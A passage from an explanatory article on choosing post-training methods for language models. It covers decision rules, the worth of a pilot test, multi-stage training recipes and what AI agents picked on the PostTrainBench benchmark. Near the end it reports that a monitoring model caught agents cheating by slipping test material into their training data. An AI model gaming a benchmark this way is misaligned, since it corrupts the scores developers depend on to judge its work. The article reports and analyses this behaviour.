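or when $p$ is more than about 62%. The threshold is only as precise as the scores. If B's 16-point lead on disputes could really be anything from 13 to 19, the threshold lies somewhere between 57% and 66%.

Minimax regret is useful when nobody can defend a probability, but it doesn't take good evidence about probabilities into account. If the insurer is 95% sure of routine questions, A's expected score is 78.5 and B's is 69.8, yet the rule still picks B. The choice can also depend on a method that nobody would use. If the developer adds a method C that scores 95 on routine questions and 30 on disputes, B's largest regret rises to 25 while A's stays at 16. The rule now picks A, although A's and B's scores haven't changed. Mean rank has the same weakness, which is a reason for the developer to settle the shortlist before looking at any scores.

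### When a local test is worth its cost

The insurer could also run a pilot to find out what members will ask. If each context is equally likely, B is the better choice without a pilot, with an expected score of 68. A perfect pilot would let the insurer use A for routine questions and B for disputes, for an average of $(80+66)/2$, or 73. A pilot can therefore raise the expected score by at most 5 points.

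Suppose that the pilot, like any real one, can be wrong, and that it identifies the right context 80% of the time. When it indicates routine questions, the insurer chooses A and expects 74 points. When it indicates disputes, the insurer chooses B and expects 66.8. The average is 70.4, so the pilot is now worth 2.4 points.

To compare this with the cost, the insurer has to put a price on a point. If it receives 20,000 questions a month and each one that goes to staff costs $4, a point is worth $800 a month and the pilot is worth about $1,900 a month. A $10,000 pilot would then pay for itself in a little over five months. The pilot is worthwhile if the insurer expects to keep the model for a year, but not if it will replace the base model in three months and have to repeat the comparison.

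The same pilot has no value to an insurer that is already 95% sure it will get routine questions. Even if the pilot points to disputes, that probability falls only to 83%, still above the 62% threshold, so the insurer would choose A either way. A test has value only if some result would change the decision, and this includes tests of the methods themselves. If two methods have already tied on a large local test and one is much cheaper, there is little reason to run more seeds.

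### Methods as stages of a recipe

So far the insurer has been choosing one method, but large developers usually combine several. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe how these combinations have changed. Here are some of their examples:

| Model | Year | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 2022 | SFT, reward model, PPO |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Six rounds of selecting the best sampled answers, SFT and DPO |
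| Tülu 3 | 2024 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with checkable answers |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT on selected answers, reinforcement learning |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general use |
| MiMo Flash v2 | 2026 | SFT, about six specialist models, distillation into one model |

Tülu 3 uses SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for different purposes, so asking which is best makes little sense for Tülu 3. SFT teaches the model to produce reasonable answers, which the later stages can then compare or reward.

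MiMo Flash v2 introduced a pattern that DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra have since used with more than ten specialists each. The developers train each specialist in one field, such as mathematics or coding, with SFT and then reinforcement learning. A general model, called the student, then writes its own answers, and training moves its word probabilities towards those of the specialist in the relevant field. The loss at each token is

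$$\sum_v \pi_S(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

where $\pi_S(v)$ and $\pi_T(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the specialist give to $v$ as the next token. The loss is high when the student favours tokens that the specialist would rarely use. If the student gives a token 50% and the specialist gives it 1%, that token adds about 2.0 to the loss. If the specialist gives it 40%, it adds only 0.11. Unlike GRPO, this method provides a signal even when every answer the student writes is wrong.

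Lambert and Timbers attribute the pattern partly to conflicts between goals, because training on mathematics, code and agent tasks in a single run eventually improves one at the expense of another. Separate teams can also train the specialists in parallel. But Lambert and Timbers don't report experiments that compare whole recipes, and a recipe's popularity among large companies is weak evidence that it is the best. They also note that several developers of 2026 models, including GLM-5's, use other recipes.

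Few organisations could copy these recipes anyway. In a talk that November, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warned that complete training of this kind is becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes. A company like the insurer will usually start from a model that its developer has already put through several stages, so in practice it has to choose which stage to add next.

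A method's rank can depend on the stages before it. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, adding a separate SFT stage raised ORPO's performance to DPO's level. Three methods can form 15 different sequences even if each appears at most once, which is too many for most developers to test. A more practical approach is to compare the current recipe with and without one extra stage, and to keep that stage only if the gain justifies its cost. The insurer, for instance, could compare SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO before considering anything more elaborate.

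### What AI agents choose

AI agents, which can write code, search the web and run experiments, have begun to make these choices themselves. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small base model, a target test and ten hours on one GPU, and asked them to raise the model's score using any training method. The agents could not train on the test data or substitute another model. The benchmark paired four base models with seven tests, for 28 combinations.

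Every agent relied mainly on SFT. None used PPO or KTO, and DPO appeared once, on a creative writing task. Only agents built on Anthropic's Claude models used GRPO, always after SFT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks, all of them with checkable answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 used it in 3%.

Starting with SFT was sensible because the base models solved only 1.7% of the AIME problems on average. If that were the chance of success on every problem, GRPO would have no correct answer to reinforce in about 87% of groups of eight answers. Many base models also failed because they gave answers in the wrong format, which SFT can fix quickly.

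But the agents' choices don't show that SFT is the best method, because the agents rarely tried anything else. They usually wrote several versions of the same SFT script with different data or settings. Rank and colleagues conclude that the agents treat the choice of method as largely settled. If a developer asks an agent for advice, it may therefore recommend the most familiar method without comparing it with others.

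A shortlist also needs a simple baseline, such as prompting. In the March 2026 results, the untrained base models averaged 7.5%, but they reached 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt. Only five of the 22 agent set-ups scored higher than that. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, while the versions tuned by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the overall score as a measure of broad competence at this kind of training. However, the best agent's entire lead over prompting came from one test, on function calling (writing correct commands for other software), where its models scored 75.9% and the prompted ones 1.7%. On the other six tests, its models scored between 3 points above and 7 points below the prompted ones.

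A language model that checked the runs flagged 23 cases of agents cheating by putting test material in the training data, 12 of them in Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Flagged runs received the base model's score. A developer who lets an agent choose and train a model should keep the final test questions where the agent can't access them.

The scores have risen since March. A later summary of *PostTrainBench* for the ICML conference gives about 28% for agents, against 51% for the official versions. In November, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) described several systems that improved results on the benchmark by organising the search for data, generating new examples or giving the agent a more structured workflow. *TrainExplorer* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, so the 28% is probably a low estimate of what agents could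 do by the end of the year. These improvements came from better data and better-organised work, and they don't show whether the agents would have done better with a different training method.
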